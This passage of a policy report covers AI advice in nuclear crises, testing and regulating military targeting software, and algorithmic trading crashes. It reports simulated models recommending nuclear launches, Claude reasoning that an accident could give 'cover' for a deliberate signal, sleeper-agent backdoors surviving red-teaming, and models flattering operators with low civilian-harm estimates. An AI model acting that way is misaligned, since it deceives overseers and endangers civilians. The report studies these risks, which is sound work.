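*AI Arms and Influence* later tested GPT-5.2 in games with and without deadlines. Without a deadline, the model was cautious and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won 75% of its games. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a game that removed every strategic reason for restraint. The model advised a nuclear power in the last round against a country that could not retaliate. A launch would win immediately, and the instructions said the leadership expected to win. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of the test.

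Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. The scenarios had no winners or points, and 76 of the scenarios were about escalation. In those 76, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

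| Test of GPT-5.2 | Rules | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Escalation gains territory | Reached the level of tactical use in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | The same, but time runs out | Reached that level in every game |
| Touchent | A launch always wins, with no retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | No winner and no score | Under 2% of answers |

So we can't infer from the simulations how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. They do show that its recommendations depend heavily on what it is told to achieve and what the rules reward. This is a concern because a staff officer who asks for "options to win before Friday" may get very different advice from one who asks for options to end the crisis.

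An AI's advice can also change with details that should be irrelevant, such as the language of the prompt. In one of Touchent's scenarios, where victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English rate to 93%. In the test by Jensen and colleagues, which asked each question five times, the models gave the same answer every time to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An adviser who asked a question only once could not tell whether the model would answer it consistently.

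The three 2026 tests used three different versions of Claude Sonnet, any of which may behave differently from the version a government installs. But replacing a model does not necessarily prevent escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland with eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7, and all eight escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion.

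Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the models' training data is partly responsible. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models are evidence about the models but not about how humans behave in a crisis. That is a good objection to using the games to predict wars, but it matters less for judging the advice a model would give. The larger gap is that none of these experiments measured how often human leaders would follow that advice.

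### Could better information calm a crisis?

The Cold War alarms also support the case for AI. More information ended both American alarms, and software that quickly compared independent sensors might have ended them sooner. Elbaum and Panter point out that models can process more data than people and are free of human emotion. A government that can see its rival's tanks returning to barracks has less reason to assume the worst. AI can also help officials rehearse. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a war game in which human players representing NATO members faced sustained pressure from an AI-run Russia.

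But better information can make a crisis more dangerous. If surveillance finds a rival's hidden missiles, the rival may fear a first strike and feel pressure to launch before it loses them. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that AI's speed and lack of emotion can be weaknesses, because leaders in a crisis may need to slow down and imagine their opponent's position. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. The case for AI is therefore strongest for software that checks warnings against separate evidence, and much weaker for software that recommends a military response.

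### Commitments and hotlines

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea had said in some form that humans would remain in control.

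These statements cover the decision to launch but not the advice that precedes it. A president who personally orders a strike because of a false AI assessment would still be keeping the promise. A stronger commitment could also require that leaders see the raw sensor reports alongside any AI summary, and that no AI system be the only source of a warning.

Checking whether other countries comply would be difficult. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) think Western limits on military AI make strategic sense only with verifiable international commitments. That concern is reasonable for limits that slow an army down in battle, but a government that keeps nuclear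 launch under human control also protects itself from starting a war through its own software error.

Hotlines let one side tell the other that an apparent attack was a mistake. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. But a hotline works only if the other side answers and believes the explanation. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call between the Chinese and American defence chiefs. In Payne's games, models sometimes used their own accidents to appear more dangerous, and Claude once reasoned that an accident could provide "cover" for a deliberate nuclear signal.

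## How do armed forces test and limit AI decision support?

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic testing of weapons that use autonomy, and a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not cover software that recommends targets unless that software is part of a weapon, so, like the promises on nuclear launch, it leaves out AI that only advises people.

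The directive applies when a Patriot battery's computer points out a possible target to its crew, but not when Maven points out a building to a planner, although the planner may depend on the software just as much. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this gap to an assumption that software like Maven preserves human judgement because a person still approves the strike. They think the assumption is wrong because the software has already shaped the options that the person sees.

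The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It requires weapons to work as intended against an enemy who adapts, to stay within a set area and period, and to let people stop them. If the software changes, for example because it has learned from new data, the developer must test it again. This retesting rule would be a heavy burden for decision support, because the Pentagon now wants to replace its AI models much more often than it replaces weapons.

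### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy for an "AI-first" force. It set a target of giving military users the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

In April the Joint Staff revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets. The document isn't public, but Bloomberg reviewed it for a story published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. Humans now initiate them. The doctrine also has new material on reducing civilian harm, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's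 AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

President Trump signed the third document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. He ordered national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment of AI, but also to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. He gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, which may stay classified. He also revoked President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject and its accompanying guidance. That guidance did cover one important kind of decision support, because it barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff.

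The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps keep test results valid, since a supplier cannot secretly replace the model that was tested. But it could also delay a repair if the supplier finds a dangerous fault and officials are reluctant to interrupt operations.

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until about 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reported in late September that the Pentagon had not released a new version, and none was known to have appeared by early December. The published rule is therefore still the 2023 text, which excludes most decision support. The delay may not be a bad thing. In a June letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had asked whether 90 days was enough time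 to analyse how the changes might endanger American troops.

### What each check can catch

Armed forces already have many ways to check targeting software and the targets it produces. The Minab strike is a hard case for these checks because the main fault was a record that was years out of date.

| Check | What it can catch | Would it have caught the stale record? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test on labelled images | A detector that misses objects or confuses them | No, because the test does not examine target records |
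| Operational test with real users | Confusing displays, staff who accept bad advice | Only if testers plant stale records |
| Red-teaming, in which testers play the enemy | Ways to deceive or corrupt the software | Only if the team also looks for neglected data |
| Check of data age and source | Old images, claims that rest on a single report | Yes, if staff must act on the result |
| Limits on place and target type | Use in conditions that nobody has tested | No, because the false label would have fitted the limits |
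| Target vetting | Weak or disputed intelligence | Probably |
| No-strike list | Protected sites that analysts have listed | Only if somebody had updated the list |
| Legal review | Unlawful weapons, and strikes that are unlawful on the stated facts | Unlikely, because lawyers relied on the record |
| Civilian-harm assessment | Civilians in or near the target | Probably, because it starts from who is there |
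| Logs and incident reports | Ignored warnings and repeated errors | Too late for the first strike |

Accuracy tests are the easiest tests to run and also the easiest to misread. Suppose a detector finds 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. In a test set with 500 of each, it flags 450 military vehicles and 25 civilian ones, so 95% of its flags are right. In a town where 100 of 10,000 vehicles are military, the same detector flags 90 military and 495 civilian vehicles, so only 15% of its flags are right. A useful test report therefore gives both error rates, so that a commander can work out what they mean where the software will be used.

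An operational test examines the staff as well as the software. It might have uncovered the belief among some Centcom staff that Maven would flag stale intelligence, but only if the testers had planted known errors, such as records that listed a closed base as open or a converted building under its old use. A team that gets only accurate records could score perfectly and still be unable to spot a false one. If a team catches 45 of 50 planted errors, its true catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%.

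Red-teaming suits deliberate threats. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe enemies who feed false sensor data to the software or corrupt a model's training data. They also warn of "sleeper agents", models that an enemy has altered to behave normally until a trigger appears. Research suggests that this behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including red-teaming, so a red team that finds nothing provides only weak evidence that a model is free of it. Nobody had tampered with the Minab record, so a red team that looked only for sabotage would probably have missed it.

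A check of data age addresses the Minab error most directly, but it needs to use the date of the newest image that somebody compared with the record. If the software used the date of the last review instead, the school might have passed, since analysts looked at the building several times without correcting its entry. Commanders also reportedly bypassed the warnings they had about old records, so a stronger design would hold back each flagged target until a named officer accepts the old intelligence in writing. Palantir's later additions to Maven check the intelligence for inconsistencies, but they will help little if staff can dismiss the alerts in bulk.

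Armed forces can limit where targeting software is used and what types of target it may nominate, much as an operational design domain limits the conditions in which a driverless car may operate. An army might let the software nominate vehicles in open desert but not in cities. These limits help when a detector's accuracy varies with terrain or weather. They would not have helped at Minab, because almost any plausible limits in a war with Iran would have allowed the software to nominate a naval base.

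Lawyers review a new weapon before an army adopts it, to decide whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. They also check before a strike whether the target is lawful. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the weapons review to cover decision support as a "means or method of warfare". This could force developers to explain how a lawyer in an operations centre is supposed to check the software's recommendations.

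American policy on drone defence has moved towards lighter review. In September Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises. Under the memo, lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. The memo applies only to drone defence, but if the Pentagon extended this approach to targeting software, how closely lawyers examined the software would depend on whether it counted as a weapon.

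Logs cannot stop the first mistake, but they can help prevent later ones. A good log would record the model version, the data behind each recommendation, the person who approved it and how long they spent. Investigators could then see if a reviewer had approved 200 targets in an hour, or if a commander had dismissed every warning about old data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want armed forces to keep the model's written reasoning, but this doesn't always match how the model reached its answer, so records of the inputs and of what people did are more reliable evidence.

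### Why testing is hard

Testers of targeting software have few confirmed cases to check its output against. After a strike, analysts can often see that a building has collapsed but not who was inside. If reviewers reject a target, usually nobody investigates it further, so the army seldom learns whether they were right. A count of known errors will therefore probably understate the total.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of a targeting system's recommendations are wrong, testers need about 300 independently verified recommendations with no errors. This figure comes from the rule of three, which also applies to driverless cars with no recorded deaths. If a new model arrives every month and behaves differently, much of that evidence loses its value, and testers need another 300. Earlier tests of the database and the staff's procedures remain useful, which is one reason to test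 these separately from the model.

Test results may also go out of date within months, because an enemy that learns what a detector looks for can build decoys or hide its launchers among civilian vehicles. Gallego raised the possibility that an adversary could deliberately trigger friendly fire or civilian deaths so that an American ally stops letting US forces use its bases.

Sometimes the enemy differs from the one in the training data from the start. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of software rewarded in training for decisions "coherent with existing doctrine". Such software may advise well against a conventional army but badly against irregular fighters, whose tactics are by definition hard to include in training data.

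The same memo warns of models whose output matches what operators want to hear, such as a low estimate of civilian harm when a high one would complicate the mission. An average accuracy score might not reveal this bias. Testers could check for it by submitting the same target twice, once in neutral wording and once with a note that the commander is eager to strike, and comparing the casualty estimates. In the experiments on simulated crises, small changes in wording could alter a model's advice, so this test seems well worth the small effort.

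### Who does the testing

Some of the teams that build military AI don't know what will happen to it after release. In October 2026 the GAO reported on a survey of ten officials, each involved in one AI project. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the results:

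- Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.
- Four said that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI.
- Six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use.

Testing is meant to find risks, so the last figure is not bad news in itself, but it is unclear whether the other four teams had looked for any. Most of the officials had at least begun to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. The ten projects come from more than 300, so we cannot use them to estimate how common these problems are. The principles are also not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they come from a memo, not a formal instruction.

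The Pentagon division that teaches staff about the principles had authority to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of those posts, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

The Pentagon has also cut the staff who check operational tests. Its office of operational test and evaluation, which is independent of the services that buy weapons, oversees the tests in which troops try out new ones under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended the office's contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, an account of another GAO report. He expected to save $300 million a year and make the forces more efficient. Staffing has partly recovered since, but a smaller office still has to judge systems that change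 faster than before.

In the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress created a team to write a standard framework for assessing the military's AI models. The framework is due in 2027. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for tests in the meantime, especially for AI that contributes to decisions on the use of force. They also propose simulated "military ranges" that would test models under time pressure and in crises that could escalate. NSPM-11 includes a similar proposal for a national security AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

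### Should decision support count as a weapon?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, and people would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, makes the broader proposal of treating the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The rules would then cover the software regardless of what launches the missile.

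Officials see less need for new rules because people are already responsible for using AI lawfully. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said this responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the directive as a Pentagon official and later co-wrote the aircraft identification study, said he was not very worried about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Republican senator Mike Rounds warned that an AI policy can be out of date six months after officials write it.

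The case for faster adoption also rests on the software's benefits to commanders. Emelia Probasco of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, wrote the 2024 study that estimated how much labour Maven saved the 18th Airborne Corps. In *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), she and her colleagues argue that decision support can give commanders a better picture of a battle and more time to think. They also want commanders to define the scope of each system, train its users and keep looking for risks. Refusing such tools could also harm civilians, if an army's staff then know less about what surrounds a target.

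Holding people responsible after a strike is a poor substitute for checking beforehand, and I find the critics' diagnosis more convincing than some of their remedies.

 

Several people had reviewed the Minab site, so requiring careful review at each stage adds little unless the rule also requires evidence from outside the target database. Testing Maven as a weapon would have revealed more about its detection errors without correcting the false record. Mandatory vetting, a limit on the age of images and a named officer who signs for exceptions would have addressed the failure more directly. The Pentagon could adopt all three without settling what counts as a weapon.

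A wider definition that covered every program contributing to a strike could also include mapping tools and translation software, leaving reviewers less time for the systems that rank targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms, which people often confuse, instead of replacing them. A narrower trigger for review might work better, such as any software that nominates targets, ranks them or estimates civilian harm.

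The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This extends the directive's phrase from weapons to planning, but NOTUS notes that the bill does not explain what this judgement involves. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. But Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. Congress was still working on the annual defence bill in early December.

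### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

Britain's rules cover military AI in general, so they are broader than the American directive. The Ministry of Defence's policy, Joint Service Publication 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. NATO's principles include "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. France uses the term "appropriate control". A French admiral told the news agency AFP that this varies with the system and the situation.

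Such wording can apply to both a drone and a target list, but it leaves a commander to decide what is appropriate. It doesn't specify how long a reviewer should spend on a target or how recent an image must be, so an army under pressure could approve each target in a minute and still believe that it had complied.

The UN talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons, so they mostly don't cover decision support. In *'A moral red line'?*, Rabechault and Zamora quote Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, who called the agenda "very narrow" because it leaves out the growing use of AI to generate targets. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked what kind of supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement instead of rubber-stamping a machine's recommendations.

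The Washington Post reported in September that the United States and Russia had forced negotiators to drop a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS. In October, 163 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for a resolution urging negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China was among nine countries that abstained, according to tv3.lt's *Rusija ir Ukraina jau išbando, o JT ieško būdų apriboti*.

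On 21 November the governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draft them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not decide whether the rules would be binding. Unless the experts extend the rules to decision support, a country could follow them fully and still fire a missile at an address that its software took from an old database.

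## How do trading algorithms ruin a firm or crash a market?

Trading programs cause accidents in two main ways. A fault inside one firm can make its software send orders that nobody wanted, and the firm has to pay for them. Programs at different firms can also react to one another and push prices far from what anyone thinks the shares are worth, even when each program works as designed.

Most of the programs in these accidents followed hand-written rules, and official investigators did not blame machine learning for any of the accidents. High-frequency trading firms keep their strategies secret, so some may have used models that learned from data. But the rules central to each accident were often simple enough to state in a sentence.

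### Old code on one server: Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders ("parent" orders) into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send ten orders for 100 each. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the 2012 accident to a change the firm made in 2005.

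The router had once included a function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter earlier in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After this change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely if it ran.

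In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a marker on an order that tells the software which function to run. By mistake, a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

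On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router, so it kept sending orders. The router produced about four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

Knight had several chances to catch the fault:

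- From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
- After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit could not stop any orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it.
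- Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still held Power Peg, so orders with the flag now triggered it there too.

Going back to the previous version, a common first response to a bad update, made things worse here because that version contained the fault. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so staff tried to diagnose the problem while the router kept trading.

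After about 45 minutes, Knight owned $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it did not own and would have to buy back. If these positions grew at an even pace, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, and an automatic stop at the $2 million limit would have acted within about a second.

Knight's own orders had moved the prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, it accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. A firm that pushes a price up by buying usually has to sell for less once it stops. Knight lost more than $460 million, which was about 7% of the value of the positions and about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction. It merged with another trading firm, GETCO, the following July.

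The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the accident. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether others could send erroneous orders. Waymo's first fix for school buses similarly left part of the fault in place.

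### A number in the wrong field: Citigroup

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed the value into the units field, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, one of Britain's two main financial regulators. The software multiplied 58 million by the price of a unit, which must have been about $7,650, and created a basket worth $444 billion.

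| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| Basket the trader created | $444 billion |
| Stopped by limits in the order-entry system | $248 billion |
| Blocked on arrival in the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended by the trading system during the sale | $163 billion |
| Orders that no automatic control stopped | $26 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

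The order-entry system warned the trader with a pop-up that listed 711 messages but showed only 18 at a time. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the messages were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The software allowed the trader to dismiss the rest without scrolling through them, and the trader did so. A second pop-up then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

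The orders went to an algorithm that sells gradually through the day and aims for the average price, weighted by trading volume. It followed its instructions correctly. Its gradual pace limited the damage, but in 14 minutes it sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close. London was on holiday that day, which probably left fewer buyers.

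Two monitoring teams failed to help. One had handed its work to another desk eight minutes before the error because staff were on leave, and that desk did not act on 284 alerts. The other team's software filtered out most of the alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had discovered the mistake and cancelled the orders. Citigroup lost $48 million.

A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that the firm tested its algorithms one system at a time and never followed an order through all the systems.

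That weakness had already cost the firm $2.7 million in May 2018, when a client asked it to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, which should have had no effect on the market. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff split the buy order and sent two million shares of it, but didn't notice the rejected sell order until after the closing auction. Their purchase drove up the price, which fell back the next morning.

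### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

By 2:30 p.m. on May 6, 2010, before the Flash Crash began, worries about Greek debt had pushed the Dow Jones index of American shares down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate futures and shares.

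At 2:32 a mutual fund group, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the group had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

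High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell at great speed, probably bought many of the first contracts. They seldom hold more than three or four thousand. After building up about 3,300, they sold 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, and the price fell 3% in those four minutes. Few long-term investors were buying, so they traded contracts back and forth with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

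The fund's program based how much it sold on trading volume, and repeated trading of the same contracts raised that volume without adding lasting buyers. Suppose every contract the program sells changes hands *n* times within a minute. Those trades alone lead it to sell 0.09 × *n* contracts in the next minute for each one it sold before. If *n* is 5, the effect shrinks by more than half each minute. If *n* is above about 11, the program speeds up in response to its own sales. How close the market came to that threshold is unknown, but the joint report found that the program sold faster as volume rose.

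By 2:45:28 the offers to buy the E-mini had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The futures exchange's software then halted trading in it for five seconds, though traders could still place and change orders. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover when trading resumed.

The fall had already spread to shares because arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, had been buying the cheap futures and selling the corresponding shares. Many market makers' programs paused automatically because prices had moved too far. Their staff then had to judge whether the data were wrong, whether exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with unbalanced positions, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. Some market makers offered worse prices, and a significant number left the market.

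There were then almost no buyers for orders to sell at any price. Some of these orders were filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices, such as one cent or $100,000, that market makers post when they must quote a price but do not want to trade. Accenture's shares traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

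Each market maker had a good reason to pause, but when so many paused at once, the market lost the buyers it needed. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some falling shares, including Procter & Gamble. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, noted in its analysis of the day that orders then moved to other venues, possibly with fewer buyers, and prices kept falling. The five-second halt worked better partly because the E-mini traded on only one exchange, so orders could not go elsewhere.

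### A small order book that runs away

A hypothetical market shows how these reactions combine. Buyers offer to buy 300 shares at $100, 300 at $99, and so on at every dollar below. Market makers place half of the offers at each price, and long-term investors place the other half. Once the best remaining offer is $98, the market makers' programs withdraw their offers and sell the shares they have bought.

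A fund's program sells as many shares each minute as everyone traded in the minute before, starting with 300. (The real program's share was 9%, but a larger one keeps the example short.)

| Minute | Fund sells | Market makers | Offers left at each price | Best offer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | Buy 150 | 300 | $99 |
| 2 | 300 | Buy 150, then withdraw | 150 | $98 |
| 3 | 300 | Sell 300 | 150 | $94 |
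| 4 | 600 | Have left | 150 | $90 |

In the third minute, the market makers sell alongside the fund. Together they sell 600 shares, but buyers offer to buy only 150 at each price, so the best offer drops by $4. Volume has doubled, so the fund sells twice as much in the fourth minute, and the price drops by another $4.

The fund has sold 1,500 shares in total. If the market makers had stayed and kept their shares, the same sale would have used up the offers to buy from $100 to $96 and left the best offer at $95. The reactions of the two kinds of program doubled the fall from $5 to $10, although neither had a bug.

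A pause in trading after the third minute could have stopped this. If investors who thought the shares were worth $98 had used the pause to place offers to buy 600 shares at $97, the fund would have made its next sale at $97, and the price would have risen.

### What caused the Flash Crash?

The regulators' report treats the fund's sale as the trigger. CME Group (2010) objected the day after the report was published, noting that the sale made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. The fund also sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

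The figure for the whole day matters little, since the crash lasted minutes. The 5% is a better objection, but the total it is based on includes contracts that fast traders passed back and forth. The joint report has a more useful comparison for 2:32 to 2:45. Among traders building up or reducing lasting positions, sellers sold about 80,000 contracts net and buyers bought about 50,000. The fund's program sold 35,000 of the 80,000. Without it, and if nobody else had behaved differently, this buying would have slightly exceeded the selling.

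CME Group also had an interest in the answer, because the sale took place on its exchange. But the sale cannot be the whole explanation, because the price rose while the fund sold the other 40,000 contracts after the halt. It sold them in about six minutes, roughly two and a half times as fast as before. The effect of the selling depended on how many buyers were present.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines whether high-frequency traders were to blame. Using records of every E-mini trade over four days, the researchers sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading volume and position size, and classed 16 very active ones as high-frequency traders. The relationship between these accounts' trading and price movements did not change when the market fell. The high-frequency traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could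 not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

The fast firms could have contributed to the crash even if, as this finding indicates, they did not suddenly change how they traded. A program that always sells when its holding grows too large is harmless on most days but adds to the fall when other buyers are scarce. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that the firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediacy, which means trading at once against other people's offers instead of waiting.

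Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* (2019) emphasises the links between markets. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell SPY until the prices match, so buyers of SPY indirectly support the E-mini. Menkveld and Yueshen found that this link broke down shortly before the crash, so the fund selling E-minis had to rely on buyers in the futures market alone. At the widest gap, a seller could have got over 1% more for SPY than for the E-mini.

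They estimate that the large seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling at poor prices, or about 2% to 6% of the value of the sale. Yueshen therefore calls the seller a victim in *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge). The seller could still have started the fall, because a program that sells without regard to price keeps selling as its losses grow. The paper calls its evidence "suggestive". Arbitrageurs may have stopped because the market was already in trouble, in which case the broken link made the crash worse but didn't start it.

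Researchers also disagree about how the program sold. Kirilenko and colleagues cite the data firm Nanex, which argued that the program never placed orders that would trade at once. If it had only posted offers and waited for buyers, it could not have pushed the price down so directly. Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best price available. That supports the regulators' account that the program pushed the price down in a thin market.

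### The spoofer in London

Manipulation also played some part in the Flash Crash. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in west London, pleaded guilty in an American court to spoofing and wire fraud. According to the charges, he used a program that placed large E-mini sell orders just above the market price and kept moving them so that nobody would accept them. On the day of the crash, these orders at times made up at least a fifth of all standing sell orders.

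Many sell orders at once can lead other programs to predict that the price is about to fall, so they sell or lower their offers to buy. Sarao's orders probably helped make buyers cautious that afternoon. But he switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used it on many other days without a crash.

Sarao received a year of home detention in 2020. His conviction shows that he manipulated the market, but not how much of the crash he caused. The regulators' 2010 report did not mention him, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without his orders or without the fund's. The crash was partly a result of misuse, although the fund, the fast traders and the market makers did not intend it.

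### Treasury bonds in 2014

On 15 October 2014 a similar swing hit US Treasury bonds, one of the most heavily traded markets in the world. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. the yield on the ten-year bond, the annual return a buyer would earn, fell by 0.16 percentage points and then returned to about where it had been. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so this was a flash rally, in which the price rose roughly 1.4%. No news during those minutes explained it.

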